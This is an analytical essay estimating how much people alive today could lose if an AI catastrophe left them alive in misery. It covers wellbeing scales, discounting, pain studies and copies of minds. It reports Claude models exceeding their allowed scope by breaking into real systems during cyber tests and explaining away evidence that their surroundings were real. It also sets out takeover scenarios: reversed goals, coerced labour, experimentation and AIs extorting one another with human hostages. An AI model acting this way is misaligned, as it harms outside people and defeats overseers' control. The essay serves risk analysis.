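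| What people judged | Respondents | Neutral point | Value of a year at 1 out of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| When life is worse than dying | 70 in Ghana and Kenya | 0.56 | +0.44 |
| When life is no longer worth living | 79 in the UK | 1.26 | −0.26 |
| Time trade-offs | 75 in the UK | 2.00 | −1.00 |
| Policies that save people from dying | 1,800 in Brazil, China and the UK | 2.39 | −1.39 |
| When they would prefer being alive to being dead | 35, probably in the UK | 2.49 | −1.49 |
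| Policies that save people from non-existence | 1,800 in Brazil, China and the UK | 2.54 | −1.54 |
| When they are neither satisfied nor dissatisfied | 128 in the UK | 5.30 | −4.30 |
| When an extra year is minimally acceptable | 101, probably in the UK | 6.05 | −5.05 |

The eight results average 2.82, but they come from different questions. The questions relevant to bad survival compare life with death or non-existence, and their results all fall between 0.56 and 2.54. The UK Treasury's guidance cites a neutral point of 2, which is within that range. Dupret and Plant would prefer that people cite the whole set of surveys, because the 2 comes from an unpublished study of 75 people.

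Even so, the evidence is thin. Two of the UK figures, 1.26 and 5.30, come from a pilot survey of 128 people in *Can we trust wellbeing surveys?* (Samuelsson, Dupret and colleagues, 2023). None of them rated their own life at 0 or 1, so they were estimating the point where life stops being worth living while rating their own lives some way above it.

The gap between those two figures suggests that people can be more dissatisfied than satisfied with a life without thinking it worse than death. Dupret and Plant propose that this may be because people expect someone whose life satisfaction is only 2 out of 10 to have about as much happiness as unhappiness from day to day. If so, the neutral point could be around 2 on a life satisfaction scale and 5 on a happiness scale.

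A 0-to-10 scale also limits how badly a year can be rated. The lowest answer is 0, so with a neutral point of *N*, the worst possible year is worth −*N*. If the neutral point is 2, the worst year is worth −2 and a good year, rated 7, is worth +5. The worst year then has a severity, *s*, of 2/5 = 0.4, which is milder than the worst state in the EQ-5D. If the neutral point is 5, the same two years are worth −5 and +2, so *s* is 2.5. Both values of *s* follow from the scale's lower limit and the choice of neutral point, not from anyone's judgement about extreme suffering.

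### What makes death bad

Whether dying could be better for someone than living on depends on why death is bad, so putting a negative number on a year of life doesn't settle the question. On the deprivation account, for which Samuelsson and colleagues cite the philosopher Thomas Nagel's 1970 discussion, death is bad only to the extent that it takes away a good future. If the life ahead would have been bad overall, death is good for the person because it prevents more bad than good.

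The comparison with death covers a person's whole remaining life. Suppose a captive suffers for two years at a value of −3 a year, then is freed and lives another forty good years, each worth 1. Her remaining life is worth −6 + 40 = 34 good years, so dying at the start would have been a great loss, even though each of the first two years was far below the neutral point. Her outcome isn't worse than death, but it would be if she were never freed and lived on in the same state. During the first two years, she couldn't know which of these lives she was living.

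The ancient Greek philosopher Epicurus held that death is not bad for the person who dies, because no one still exists to be worse off once they are dead. Defenders of the deprivation account, which holds that death is bad because of the good life it takes away, reply that a loss can be bad for someone who never feels it. Someone who never learns that a relative stole their inheritance is still worse off. Epicureans can answer that this person, unlike someone who has died, exists while being worse off.

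If Epicurus was right that death does not harm the person who dies, an estimate should not subtract the good years that people lose by dying. A quick and painless extinction would then not harm the people alive today, and the extra centuries that Bostrom hopes for would no longer count as a reason to launch superintelligence. Suffering would still be bad for those who live through it. An Epicurean might deny that death would *benefit* a captive, since someone who no longer exists can't be better off either, but her years of misery would still count against any choice that led to them. Bad survival would therefore make up nearly all the harm an AI catastrophe could do to people alive today.

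Most people think dying young is a serious misfortune, and Lewis, Bostrom and others all assume this in their estimates. The deprivation account is the natural one to use with these estimates. It puts death and bad survival on the same scale, and either can be worse, depending on how good or bad the years ahead would be.

### A comfortable life without power

Survivors of an AI takeover might not suffer at all. For example, an AI might keep a woman housed, fed, entertained and healthy, but she would never again have a say in anything important. Whether her life is worse than death depends partly on what makes a life go well, and philosophers have three main kinds of answer.

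Hedonists think that a life is good to the extent that it contains more pleasure than suffering. If a person enjoys most of her days, hedonists would say that her life is well above the neutral point, and perhaps better than the one she had before. The best-known objection comes from Robert Nozick, who imagined a machine that could give people any experiences they liked while they floated in a tank. Many people say they would refuse to plug in for life, which suggests that they care about more than how their lives feel. But they are choosing an ordinary life over the machine, which doesn't show that they would choose death over it.

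According to preference theories, a life goes well if the person gets what they want. Powerlessness frustrates some of this woman's wishes, possibly some of her deepest ones. But she may also want to see her friends, read, eat well and watch her children grow up, and she can still do all of that. Billions of people have lived under rulers they could not influence or remove, and the great majority still wanted to live. A preference theorist would call her life worse than death only if she understood her situation and would rather die than go on living. Some people might prefer death if they cared about freedom above everything else.

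According to objective-list theories, certain things are good for us whether or not we want or enjoy them. Typical lists include knowledge, friendship, achievement, pleasure and control over one's own life. The woman has lost control over her life and probably much of her chance to achieve anything, so her life is worse than a free one. But a missing good only brings a life closer to zero. Her life would fall below zero only if the list also included things that are bad in themselves, such as subjection or degradation, and these outweighed all the friendship and pleasure she still has.

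Her life is harder to judge if the AI alters her mind so that she no longer minds being powerless. A hedonist would have to count this as an improvement if it makes her happier. Preference theorists would disagree among themselves, because her new wishes are met but the ones she would have had without interference are not. Redwood Research goes by the wishes people had before the change when it decides whom to count as dead. An objective-list theorist could say that the manipulation adds to her losses, since she no longer understands her own situation.

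The usual measures would miss this. She might report a life satisfaction of 9 out of 10 and no problems on the EQ-5D, so an estimate based on either would place her among the best-off people alive. Anyone who thinks the manipulation harms her has to subtract that harm from the estimate separately.

On most versions of these theories, then, disempowerment makes a life worse, but not worse than death. An estimate should count it as survival with a lower quality weight, not as part of *h*. At a weight of 0.6, forty comfortable but powerless years are worth 24 QALYs, compared with zero for dying at the start. But an AI or a ruler who treats a disempowered person well could stop doing so, and she could do nothing about it. The chance of that happening does belong in *h*, because she would then suffer.

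### Whether being free to leave sets a floor

One argument holds that bad survival, meaning a life worse than death, is impossible for anyone who is free to end their life. Suppose that the rest of a person's life is worth *V* and that being dead is worth zero. If the person can always choose between them, they get the larger value, so their future can never be worth less than zero.

The argument is weak even for people who are free. It assumes that they know what *V* is, but people in despair are often badly wrong about it, because despair distorts how the future looks and often lifts. Many people who were once certain that nothing good lay ahead have later been glad to be alive. The fact that someone goes on living doesn't show that *V* is positive either, because people also live for their children, for their faith, or in the hope of rescue. And the floor could apply only to the future,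 not to suffering that someone has already endured.

The designers of trade-off interviews faced a version of the same problem. Torrance's original question for states worse than dead put the healthy years before the bad ones. Tilling and colleagues note that respondents might imagine enjoying the healthy years and then avoiding the rest, which would make their answers meaningless. The British study in the 1990s put the bad years first for this reason. Lead-time trade-off puts them last again, so a negative score makes sense only if the respondent imagines having to live through them. Anyone who assumed they could avoid the bad years would value the longer life at exactly its ten healthy years and so give the state a score of zero, however terrible it was. This could explain some of the answers that cluster at zero.

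People under someone else's total control cannot choose to die, because whoever controls their bodies, surroundings and medical care also decides whether their lives go on. They therefore get *V* even when it is far below zero, instead of the larger of *V* and zero. An ordinary tyrant's control is rarely so complete, and it ends when the victim dies of old age, if not before. An AI that could watch people constantly and cure their illnesses might remove both limits.

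## How much could one person lose?

Someone who survives an AI catastrophe in misery loses the good years she would otherwise have had, and she suffers on top of that. If she would have had *B* good years and instead lives *T* years at severity *s*, her total loss in good years is

*B* + *s* × *T*

Someone who dies at once loses only *B*, so the extra loss from bad survival depends on how long the person survives and how bad each year is.

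### How long it could last

Medicine that keeps people young would work just as well on a prisoner. Bostrom calls his figure of 1,400 years conservative, because superintelligence could also prevent many deaths from causes other than ageing, such as accidents and infections. A captor who wanted to keep people alive could prevent those deaths too.

Suppose *s* is 1, so that a bad year is as far below the neutral point as a good year is above it. Compared with a world without superintelligence, the average person loses 40 years by dying. If she survives in misery for 1,400 years, she loses 40 + 1,400 = 1,440 years, or 36 times as much. If her captor does nothing about ageing and she lives out her normal 40 years in misery, she loses 80 years, only twice as much as by dying.

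The ratio of 36 also depends on the baseline. Compared with a successful launch that would have given her 1,400 good years, she loses 1,400 years if she dies and 2,800 if she survives badly, only twice as much. The outcomes have the same values under either baseline: 1,400 good years after a successful launch, 40 without superintelligence, zero for immediate death and −1,400 for bad survival. The gaps between these values also stay the same, so they are a safer guide than any ratio.

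### Discounting one's own future suffering

Much of Bostrom's analysis discounts future years at 3%. With a yearly risk of death *m* and a discount rate *ρ*, a person can expect 1/(*m* + *ρ*) discounted years. At 3%, this gives 1/(0.025 + 0.03) ≈ 18.2 for an ordinary remaining life and 1/(0.000714 + 0.03) ≈ 32.6 for one expected to last 1,400 years. With *s* still at 1, the loss from bad survival is the sum of the two, or about 50.7 when the unrounded figures are added.

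| Discount rate | Loss from death | Loss from 1,400 years of bad survival | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40 | 1,440 | 36 |
| 1.5% | 25 | 88.6 | 3.5 |
| 3% | 18.2 | 50.7 | 2.8 |

At a 3% discount rate, duration no longer matters much. Misery lasting an ordinary remaining lifetime is twice as bad as death, and making it 35 times longer only raises the ratio to 2.8. Severity matters as much as before, because discounting doesn't reduce the weight of a bad year that starts today.

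People disagree about whether anyone should discount their own suffering like this. Bostrom's death rates already account for the chance that a person won't live to see a given year. The 3% discount rate is a pure time preference, which means caring less about something only because it comes later. At that rate, a day of torment three hundred years from now counts about one eight-thousandth as much as a day of torment now, so twenty years of it then would count for less than one day now.

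The Victorian philosopher Henry Sidgwick held that a rational person cares equally about every part of her life. Future pain will hurt just as much when it comes, however far away it seems now. People do discount the future, but often in ways they wouldn't defend. Bostrom describes a swimmer who has decided to go in and then balks at the cold water. A constant discount rate could explain her hesitation only if it were around 50% a minute, which would be absurd in most other decisions.

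A better defence of discounting is that people change. Derek Parfit argued that someone may reasonably care less about her distant future if her later self will share few of her memories, plans and character traits. After three hundred years, the two selves may have little in common. But this is a reason to discount for change rather than for time, and a captive whose days are all alike might change slowly. Bernard Williams raised a further doubt. He thought that if he were told he would be tortured tomorrow, he would still be afraid after learning that his memories would be wiped first.

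Hardly anyone has considered centuries of torment when forming their preferences. This makes it less convincing to argue that an estimate of such an outcome should use people's actual discount rates because anything else is paternalistic, though that argument seems reasonable for pensions and holidays.

Anyone who stops discounting suffering also has to stop discounting happiness, or explain why the two differ. Without discounting, a successful launch gains the average person 1,360 years and bad survival at *s* = 1 loses her 1,440, so the two nearly match. At a 3% discount rate, the gain shrinks to 14.4 years and the loss to 50.7. Discounting makes bad survival look milder compared with death, but it also makes the loss about three and a half times as large as the gain.

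Good and bad years might need different treatment if good years lose value as they accumulate. Bostrom considers a "full cup" view, on which living far beyond seventy adds little to a life. He rejects it, partly because old age now comes with illness and loneliness that better medicine could remove. He also cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over, in which more than two thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year for excellent health. Even if the view were right, it would apply only to good years. It's hard to believe that another seventy years of suffering would do little harm to someone who has already suffered for seventy.

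### How bad the worst suffering is

Health economists' scores don't help much in setting an upper limit on *s*, because their interview methods limit the lowest possible score to about −1. Researchers who study pain have tried to measure the extremes more directly.

Gómez-Emilsson and Percy (2023), in *The heavy-tailed valence hypothesis*, argue that the most intense pains and pleasures are at least a hundred times as intense as the mildest. A scale from 0 to 10, read literally, cannot represent such a range. They analysed answers from 97 adults who had rated their worst and second-worst painful experiences on a 0-to-10 slider and then said how many times worse the worst one was. The median ratings were 9.6 and 8.0, which would make the worst experience 1.2 times as bad as the second-worst, but the median direct answer was that it was twice as bad. For 86% of respondents, the direct answer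 was larger than their own ratings implied. Gómez-Emilsson and Percy suggest that people use the scale fairly evenly up to about 8 and then compress everything worse into the top.

The survey is suggestive, but it falls well short of establishing a hundredfold range. A pain a hundred times as intense as the mildest is six or seven doublings above it, and the survey covered only the last doubling. Some people may also say "twice as bad" when they mean "a lot worse". Of the 77 people whose answers about pain were otherwise usable, 12 rated their second-worst experience above their worst.

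Other studies asked people to trade pain against time or to compare pains of different strength. Schuck-Paim, Alonso and Hamilton, of the Welfare Footprint Project, reviewed them, hoping to find a single scale for animal suffering. The ratios in these studies vary enormously.

| Who judged the pain | What they compared | How many times worse |
|---|---|---|
| Back pain patients, trading years of life | Severe and mild pain | 12 |
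| Chronic pain patients, on paper | Severe and mild pain | 6.5 |
| Chronic pain patients, face to face | Severe and mild pain | 1.7 |
| Cancer patients | Excruciating and just noticeable pain | About 19 |
| Patients after surgery | Excruciating and just noticeable pain | About 63 |
| People receiving electric shocks | Hardest and mildest shock | Over 3,000 |
| People touching hot surfaces | Worst and mildest pain | 4,000 to 25,000 |

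Part of the variation comes from the methods. In the chronic pain study, switching from a paper form to an interview cut the ratio from 6.5 to 1.7. The studies also start from different levels of pain, and a ratio can be almost arbitrarily large if the mildest pain barely hurts.

*Prospective longitudinal cohort questionnaire assessment of labouring women's preference* (2014) avoided some of these problems by having 40 women choose between stronger pain for a shorter time and milder pain for longer. They chose before labour and again within a day of giving birth. In every pair, intensity multiplied by time was the same for both options. Most women preferred the milder, longer pain, and the preference was stronger after they had given birth. According to Schuck-Paim and colleagues, the women preferred eighteen hours at 1 out of 10 to two hours at 9. They therefore treated a 9 as more than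 nine times as bad as a 1, although we can't tell from their answers how much more.

Money is another possible measure. Lancaster University's *How much does it hurt?* reports experiments in which more than 300 volunteers felt mild pain and then either rated it or named the sum they would accept to feel it again. The sums allowed more accurate comparisons than the ratings did. But nobody could ethically run the experiment with extreme pain, and some people might refuse any sum.

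All these ratios compare one pain with another, whereas *s* compares suffering with a good life. In the chronic pain study, severe pain took away only about a quarter of a year's value, which would leave an otherwise good year well above the neutral point. Getting a figure for torture requires asking how much good life a person would give up to avoid it. Someone who would sacrifice one good day to escape ten minutes of being burned treats that pain as 144 times as bad as good life is good, since a day contains 144 periods of ten minutes.

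A severity of 144 for a whole year would require burning without pause, and a person might lose consciousness or die long before the year ended. The *s* in an estimate is an average over good and bad hours, including sleep. If a captive spends one hour a day in pain that severe and the other 23 at the neutral point, the average is 144/24 = 6. Over 1,400 undiscounted years, she would lose 8,440 good years, or 211 times as much as by dying. Without that one hour, each year would be worth zero, and she would be no worse off than if she had died.

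Schuck-Paim and colleagues make the same point with an example. An animal spends ten minutes at each of four levels of pain, which they call annoying, hurtful, disabling and excruciating. If excruciating pain is between ten and a thousand times as bad as disabling pain, the ten excruciating minutes make up more than 90% of the total. Because nobody knows the right weight to within a factor of a hundred, they prefer to report the time spent at each level separately. An estimate of bad survival could also list the years people would spend confined, in distress or in extreme pain before weighting them by severity.

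### Memory and adaptation

People who compare pains in surveys usually do so from memory, and people remember the duration of pain poorly. *When More Pain Is Preferred to Less* describes an experiment in which volunteers held one hand in painfully cold water for sixty seconds. They held the other hand in equally cold water for sixty seconds, then kept it there for thirty more while the water warmed by one degree and became slightly less painful. When they could choose which trial to repeat, a significant majority chose the longer one, although it included all the pain of the shorter one plus another thirty seconds. The end of the experience seems to have mattered more to them than its length.

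If people barely notice thirty extra seconds of pain in hindsight, their intuitions about whether a thousand years of misery is ten times as bad as a hundred are probably unreliable. The pain people feel at the time is a better guide for estimating suffering, because a captive in her ninth century of misery still has to live through it, even if she will remember little of it.

The calculations so far have also assumed that *s* stays constant, and few assumptions affect the undiscounted result as much. Suppose *s* starts at 1 but halves every ten years as she gets used to her situation. The suffering then adds up to only about 14 good years, even if she lives for 1,400. Her total loss is about 54 years instead of 1,440, which is not much more than the 40 she would lose by dying.

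Psychologists have long compared lottery winners with paralysed accident victims to find out whether people return to their earlier level of wellbeing. But adjusting to a lasting disability is different from getting used to pain or fear that starts again every day. A 2025 study, *Letting Go of the Negative, Holding on to the Positive?*, reviews experiments on whether repeated exposure dulls bad feelings less than good ones. In one, repeated viewing dulled people's reactions to pleasant pictures but not to unpleasant ones. The other experiments found no significant difference, though they may have been too small to detect one. Looking at pictures in a laboratory is also very different from being held captive.

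Severe pain may get worse with time. Chronic pain can make the nervous system more sensitive, so that later pains start more easily and hurt more. Schuck-Paim and colleagues add that it can lead to helplessness and depression. Cluster headache is perhaps the clearest case of recurring extreme pain. Patients have attacks on one side of the head that last from fifteen minutes to three hours, up to eight times a day, in bouts of a week to a year. *Non‐Invasive Vagus Nerve Stimulation in Cluster Headache*, a clinical guideline, reports that patients describe the pain as worse than gunshot wounds or childbirth, and that 55% have considered suicide. Suicidal thoughts and attempts become more common the longer people have the disease, which suggests that they don't get used to the pain.

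Adaptation could make a large difference to someone who is confined and humiliated but physically well, and perhaps very little to someone in severe pain. How much people adapted would also depend on the captor. An AI that kept people in bad conditions out of indifference would leave them free to adjust. A sadistic captor might change the treatment whenever they began to adapt, or alter their brains to prevent it.

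### Whether happiness can be as intense

Gómez-Emilsson and Percy's survey also asked about pleasure. The median respondent called their best experience twice as intense as their second best, the same ratio as for pain. Pleasures may therefore vary about as widely as pains do. But the ratio compares pleasures only with other pleasures, so it doesn't show whether the best hour of someone's life was as good as the worst was bad.

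Evolution gives us a reason to expect pain to reach greater extremes than pleasure. An animal that ignores a predator may lose its life and all its future offspring, while one that misses a meal usually finds another. Natural selection would then favour animals whose worst pains override everything else, but it would not favour overwhelming pleasure as strongly. People also tend to give a loss more weight than a gain of the same size when they make choices, though this is only indirect evidence about how they feel.

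If that explanation is right, the imbalance is a feature of evolved brains and need not hold for every possible mind. Medicine advanced enough to stop ageing might also let people feel far more happiness than anyone can now. People alive today could benefit from this after a successful launch, and a year of such a life might be worth ten ordinary good years.

However, technology that could raise the upper limit of happiness could presumably also make the worst suffering worse. An estimate that multiplies the good years by ten because brains can be improved, but leaves *s* at what an ordinary brain can feel, would be biased in favour of building superintelligence. An estimate that compares torture with ordinary life, when the alternative might be centuries of extraordinary happiness, would be biased the other way. The two outcomes are not symmetrical, though, because people who are free could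 refuse to have their brains altered, and many might, while a captive would have no choice.

### Suffering that no happiness could outweigh

Some people think it is a mistake to look for the right value of *s*, because no amount of happiness could make up for the worst suffering. Mogensen (2023), in *The weight of suffering*, shows that principles that each seem plausible lead to a similar conclusion about comparing populations, which is that some suffering is so deep that nothing can compensate for it.

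When we compare populations, the people who suffer and the people who are happy can be different, and a stranger's happiness might not make up for someone's agony. Within one life, the person who suffers also gets the compensation, so the case for absolute priority rests mostly on what people in extreme pain would choose. Schuck-Paim and colleagues define excruciating pain as pain that is unbearable even for a few seconds. Someone in that state might give up any future happiness to make it stop, and she knows better than anyone else how bad it is.

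A person in agony is in no condition to think about the years ahead. The novelist Frances Burney agreed to a mastectomy without anaesthetic in 1811 and lived another 28 years. During the operation, she might well have given up all those years to end the pain, but that doesn't mean she would have been better off without them. Comfortable people make the opposite mistake because they can't properly imagine agony, so neither point of view settles the question.

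The main theoretical objection uses a series of small steps. A thousand years of slightly milder torment seem worse than one year of the worst torment, and a million years of something slightly milder again seem worse still. After enough steps, we reach an immensely long period of mild discomfort that is worse than the year of torment. If enough happiness can make up for mild discomfort, however long it lasts, then it can make up for the torment too.

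Someone who gives extreme suffering absolute priority has to reject one of the steps to avoid this result. They must hold that, at some level of pain, a short time is worse than any length of time at a level just below it. Defenders can say that something important changes at a certain point, for example when a person can no longer bear the pain for the sake of anything else. But pain seems to increase gradually, and so does the difficulty of bearing it.

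Absolute priority also has odd consequences for ordinary choices. Driving to a party carries a tiny risk of burning to death in a crash. If no happiness could outweigh that kind of pain, and small chances of it counted in the same way, no party would be worth the drive, but almost nobody lives like this. A very large but finite *s* keeps much of the view's motivation without that consequence.

If absolute priority were correct, the formula at the start would not work for anyone who crosses the threshold. No number of lost good years would equal that person's loss, so it could not be expressed as 36 or 5,000 times the loss of someone who dies. But much bad survival might never reach the threshold. A lifetime of fear and hunger in a camp can be far worse than death without a minute of the most extreme pain, and the formula would still apply to such a life.

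### Copies and faster minds

Bostrom mentions that uploading people's minds to computers and backing them up regularly could extend their lives far beyond 1,400 years, though his argument doesn't depend on this. Backups would make it even harder for a captive to escape by dying, because her captor could restart her from the last copy.

Philosophers disagree about whether an upload would be the same person as the woman who was scanned. If a person is a pattern of memories, beliefs and character, a conscious program with the same pattern could be her, even if the scan destroyed her brain. If a person is a living human animal, she died in the scanner, and the program is someone new who remembers her life. If programs can't be conscious, nobody suffers when the upload runs.

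Copying is a problem even for people who accept the first view. Suppose a captor makes a thousand copies of one woman and runs them separately. They can't all be her, because they are separate people and she is only one. Parfit's answer was that identity is not what matters. Each copy continues her mental life as an ordinary future self would, so she has reason to dread what happens to every one of them.

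An estimate limited to people alive today therefore depends heavily on whether copies count as the original person. A thousand copies that each suffer for 1,400 years at *s* = 1 add up to 1.4 million bad years. If every copy is the original woman, all of those years count as her loss. If the copies are new people, a presentist counts none of their suffering, while someone who accepts the asymmetry counts it in full, but as harm to a thousand others.

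Speed raises a similar problem even if she is never copied. A program that runs a thousand times faster than a brain might experience a thousand years in a single calendar year, so 1,400 calendar years would contain 1.4 million years of experience. A 3% discount per calendar year would reduce this to about 32,600 years. If the discount instead applies to each year she experiences, the total can't exceed 1/0.03 ≈ 33 years, however fast the program runs. The second method seems closer to what people mean by discounting their own future, but it implies that speeding up her torment a millionfold would hardly make it worse.

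These totals assume that programs can be conscious, that a faster program has proportionally more experience, and that the upload is the woman herself, all of which are disputed. It makes sense to calculate the main figure for one life, in one body and at ordinary speed, and to give any contribution from uploads separately, so that readers who doubt that a program can be a person can exclude the copies.

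## How could people alive today come to suffer for a long time under AI?

Researchers have described several ways an AI catastrophe could leave people alive in misery. In most of them, a misaligned AI has escaped human control and has some reason to keep people alive. The standard objection to these scenarios is that a misaligned AI would have no such reason. In another scenario, the AI obeys a cruel owner.

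### The argument from indifference

An AI that doesn't care about people has nothing to gain by keeping them alive and suffering. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that superintelligence would kill us all. In the book's online supplement, *So there’s at least a chance of AI keeping us alive?*, they write that by far the most likely outcome is an AI that uses up the Earth's resources for its own ends and wipes out humanity in the process. Redwood Research is more hopeful about survival, but agrees that everyone would die if an AI had all the power and no motive to keep people alive. The AI's industry might boil the oceans, or the AI might dismantle the biosphere for materials.

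Suppose an AI's goals give a weight *w* to how well people's lives go. If *w* is positive, the AI tries to treat people well, and if *w* is negative, it tries to make their lives worse. If *w* is zero, it does whatever suits its other goals, and people probably die. DiGiovanni points out that most of the goals an agent could have give no weight to suffering. If AIs got their goals at random, *w* would almost always be zero, and cases where people survive but suffer would make up a tiny share of disasters.

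But training shapes AIs' goals. Companies train AIs on human writing and on tasks that people set, and reward them for being helpful and kind to users. Redwood Research notes that people feature so prominently in this training that a misaligned AI might end up with preferences about them. Davidson (2025), in *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover*, also expects AIs to care about things humans would recognise, because he thinks the world divides naturally into concepts that both humans and AIs learn. If so, *w* would differ from zero much more often than it would by chance. Davidson expects most of the resulting goals to be good, but an AI would also need some interest in people to treat them terribly on purpose.

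### An AI that keeps people alive for its own reasons

A very powerful AI would give up almost nothing by keeping people alive. One commenter on the LessWrong post *But why would the AI kill us?* guesses that even keeping the Earth habitable would delay the AI's growth by only about a month.

An AI could use fewer resources to keep people alive by treating them less kindly. Redwood Research estimates that preserving the Earth would take the most resources, keeping people's bodies alive without it would take fewer, and keeping only uploads would take the fewest, perhaps a trillionth of what the AI has. An AI with only a very weak motive to keep people alive might choose one of the last two options. It would be choosing for people alive today, since they are the ones who exist when it takes over.

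Life in a shelter on a ruined planet would be grim, since most survivors would be grieving and none could leave. But people in prisons and refugee camps usually want to go on living, so many of these lives might still be above the neutral point. Those below it would probably not be far below, and they would last no longer than an ordinary life unless the AI also treated ageing. If someone would otherwise have had forty good years and instead spends them at a severity of 0.5, they lose the equivalent of 40 + 20 = 60 good years, compared with 40 if they had died.

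An AI that cared more about people, but in a distorted way, could do more harm. In *Won’t AIs care at least a little about humans?*, Yudkowsky and Soares compare it to a conservationist who wants to protect nature but would happily remove the mosquitoes that kill children. An AI that wanted to preserve humans might likewise edit them to suit its other preferences. They also imagine an AI that wants "free people getting what they want" and takes this too literally. It might grant people's wishes for revenge as readily as their wishes for love, and fill a small world with cruelty. Or it might upload everyone into a simulated world and leave them alone, and the first people to master the simulation would become its permanent dictators.

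The longest suffering could come from an AI that valued people's survival but not their happiness. It might cure ageing and try to prevent every death, even when someone's life had become unbearable.

Yudkowsky and Soares offer their examples as illustrations and don't expect any of them to happen. They doubt that an AI would pick up preferences from whatever ideas it comes across, as only humans may do. Redwood Research adds that an AI that thought about its goals would probably settle on something less specific than the condition of the particular humans now alive. One reader of Redwood's estimate expected any leftover concern for people to produce crude simulated humans who praise the AI all day, a future that would not include anyone alive today.

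Perhaps a better objection is that keeping people comfortable also takes few resources. If a tiny motive is enough to make an AI build a shelter, a slightly larger one would be enough to make it supply painkillers, good food and company. For people to suffer badly, the AI would have to care whether they live and not care at all how they feel. But an AI that learned about people from their writing seems likely to care about both if it cares about either, since we rarely want others to survive without also wanting them to be well.

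### A near miss

A near miss is an attempt at alignment that gives an AI goals about humans but gets an important part of them wrong. The most alarming version is a reversed goal, where developers succeed in making *w* large but get its sign wrong. DiGiovanni cites a small, harmless example from OpenAI in 2019, when researchers meant to train a language model to avoid text that people rated poorly. The model learned what people disliked, as intended, but a bug meant it was trained to produce as much of that text as possible.

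An AI with a reversed goal would try to make people's suffering as severe and long-lasting as its technology allowed, which makes this route the worst for each victim. But people alive today might not be its main victims. If it wanted as much suffering as possible and didn't care whose, digital minds might produce it more efficiently than human bodies, and the AI could kill people for their materials. People alive today would suffer for a long time only if its goal was specifically about them, or if it kept them alive along with its other victims.

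Other near misses come from a mistaken idea of what is good for people. DiGiovanni mentions an AI that cares about sentient minds but misunderstands happiness, and so deliberately creates minds that are in fact suffering. An AI could make the same mistake about living people if it judged happiness by signs such as smiles and found ways to produce the signs without the feeling.

An AI could lack a human value without making people miserable. In 2009, Yudkowsky suggested that an AI with all of humanity's values except a preference for novelty might find the best possible day and repeat it forever. A hedonist would put such a life well above the neutral point because each day would still be pleasant, though most of us would hate the idea. For a near miss to be worse than death, the AI usually has to reverse a value or leave out the avoidance of suffering.

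Developers would notice a reversed goal. A system that does the opposite of what they want fails its first tests, and they can fix it, as OpenAI could. To go uncorrected, the reversal would have to happen after the last test, perhaps in an update to a system already too powerful to correct, or the AI would have to hide it. Yudkowsky and Soares argue similarly that engineers skilled enough to give a superintelligence every human value except a love of novelty would almost surely be able to stop it from acting before they had finished. That is reassuring only if getting that close requires skill. Developers currently shape an AI's goals by rewarding its behaviour, with a limited understanding of what it learns, so they might instil most human values by luck and be unable to see what was missing.

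DiGiovanni concludes that most failures of alignment wouldn't produce an AI that wants suffering, but that failures close to success might.

### Suffering as a means to something else

An AI could also hurt people because it needed something from them. DiGiovanni uses slavery as an example. Slaveholders wanted work done and gave no weight to the people who did it, but apart from punishments, they mostly didn't set out to cause suffering. A misaligned AI that had taken over before it had enough robots might force people to mine, build and repair things for it. Conditions could be as bad as in any labour camp, and anyone the AI needed would be alive today. But it would need them only until it could replace them, which might take a few years. After that, the argument from indifference would apply again, and they would probably die.

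An AI might experiment on people for a long time to learn how human bodies and minds work, as people have experimented on animals and on other people without their consent. It might also run detailed simulations. DiGiovanni explains that these would be useful for a wide range of goals because they would produce better forecasts, but that they might be detailed enough to contain conscious beings. Whoever ran such a simulation would have a reason not to relieve the suffering in it, because interfering would make it less accurate. Bostrom has suggested that a superintelligence might simulate human minds to understand our psychology and discard them when they were no longer useful.

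An AI still trying to gain power might have reason to simulate particular people, such as the officials or engineers who could stop it. Once it had gained power, simulations of invented people would work just as well. Even a perfect simulation of a living person would be at most a copy of that person, and an estimate limited to people alive today might not count what happens to the copy.

An AI that hurts people as a means to some other goal has no reason to hurt them more than that goal requires, and every experiment on them uses resources it could use for something else. A very capable AI might also learn most of what it needed from existing data. The risk would be greater if its main goal, such as guarding a single object, took few resources, because it could then use the rest for endless research into anything that might threaten that object.

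AI systems have already harmed outsiders to finish a task, although the harm was to computers and data. In September 2026, Anthropic assessed four incidents in which its Claude models had broken into other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. The testers had told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected it to the real internet. Anthropic found two kinds of misalignment. The models were reckless, continuing the task even when this could do harm, and their reasoning was biased, since they tended to explain away evidence that their surroundings were real.

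Anthropic was most concerned about Claude Mythos 5, which published a malicious software package that 15 real systems installed. When researchers reran parts of the test with clearer signs that the internet was real, the model more readily acknowledged that it might do harm, but it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. In a simulated version of the test, it was willing to do something severely harmful about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for two newer models.

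Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes separate tests in which the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access. In 9 of 43 runs, the model went beyond what the test allowed and affected real people and organisations.

A more capable AI with the same habits might accept human suffering as a side effect of reaching its goal. But the models in these tests had been asked to carry out an attack and were running without their usual safeguards. In the four incidents from its September assessment, Anthropic found no goals beyond the assigned task and no attempt to hide what the models had done. The incidents therefore support the worry that an AI might hurt people carelessly, but they give no sign of one that wants people to suffer. Carelessness on a larger scale seems more likely to kill people than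 to keep them in misery, since keeping them alive takes some care.

### Threats between AIs

Suppose one powerful AI protects people and another is indifferent to them. The indifferent AI might threaten to hurt people to get something from the first. Redwood Research mentions threats as one of the few reasons anyone would do something terrible to a group as powerless as humans would be after a takeover, and says this would probably lead to outcomes worse than death.

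Simple arithmetic shows why such threats might be tempting. Let *G* be what the threatening AI gains if the other gives in, *C* what it costs to carry out the threat, and *p* the probability that the other gives in. If the AI always does what it threatened, making the threat pays when

*p* × *G* > (1 − *p*) × *C*, or *p* > *C*/(*G* + *C*).

A powerful AI would need very few resources to hurt captives. If what it demands is worth 99 times those resources, threatening to hurt them is worthwhile even if the threat works only slightly more than 1% of the time, and people suffer in nearly all the other cases.

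An AI could threaten to make living people suffer in order to extort an opponent that cares about them. If every powerful AI were indifferent to humans, nobody would have a reason to take them hostage. The suffering could be extreme, because the threatening AI would choose whatever its opponent most wanted to prevent. It could also last a long time if the AI wanted a reputation for carrying out its threats.

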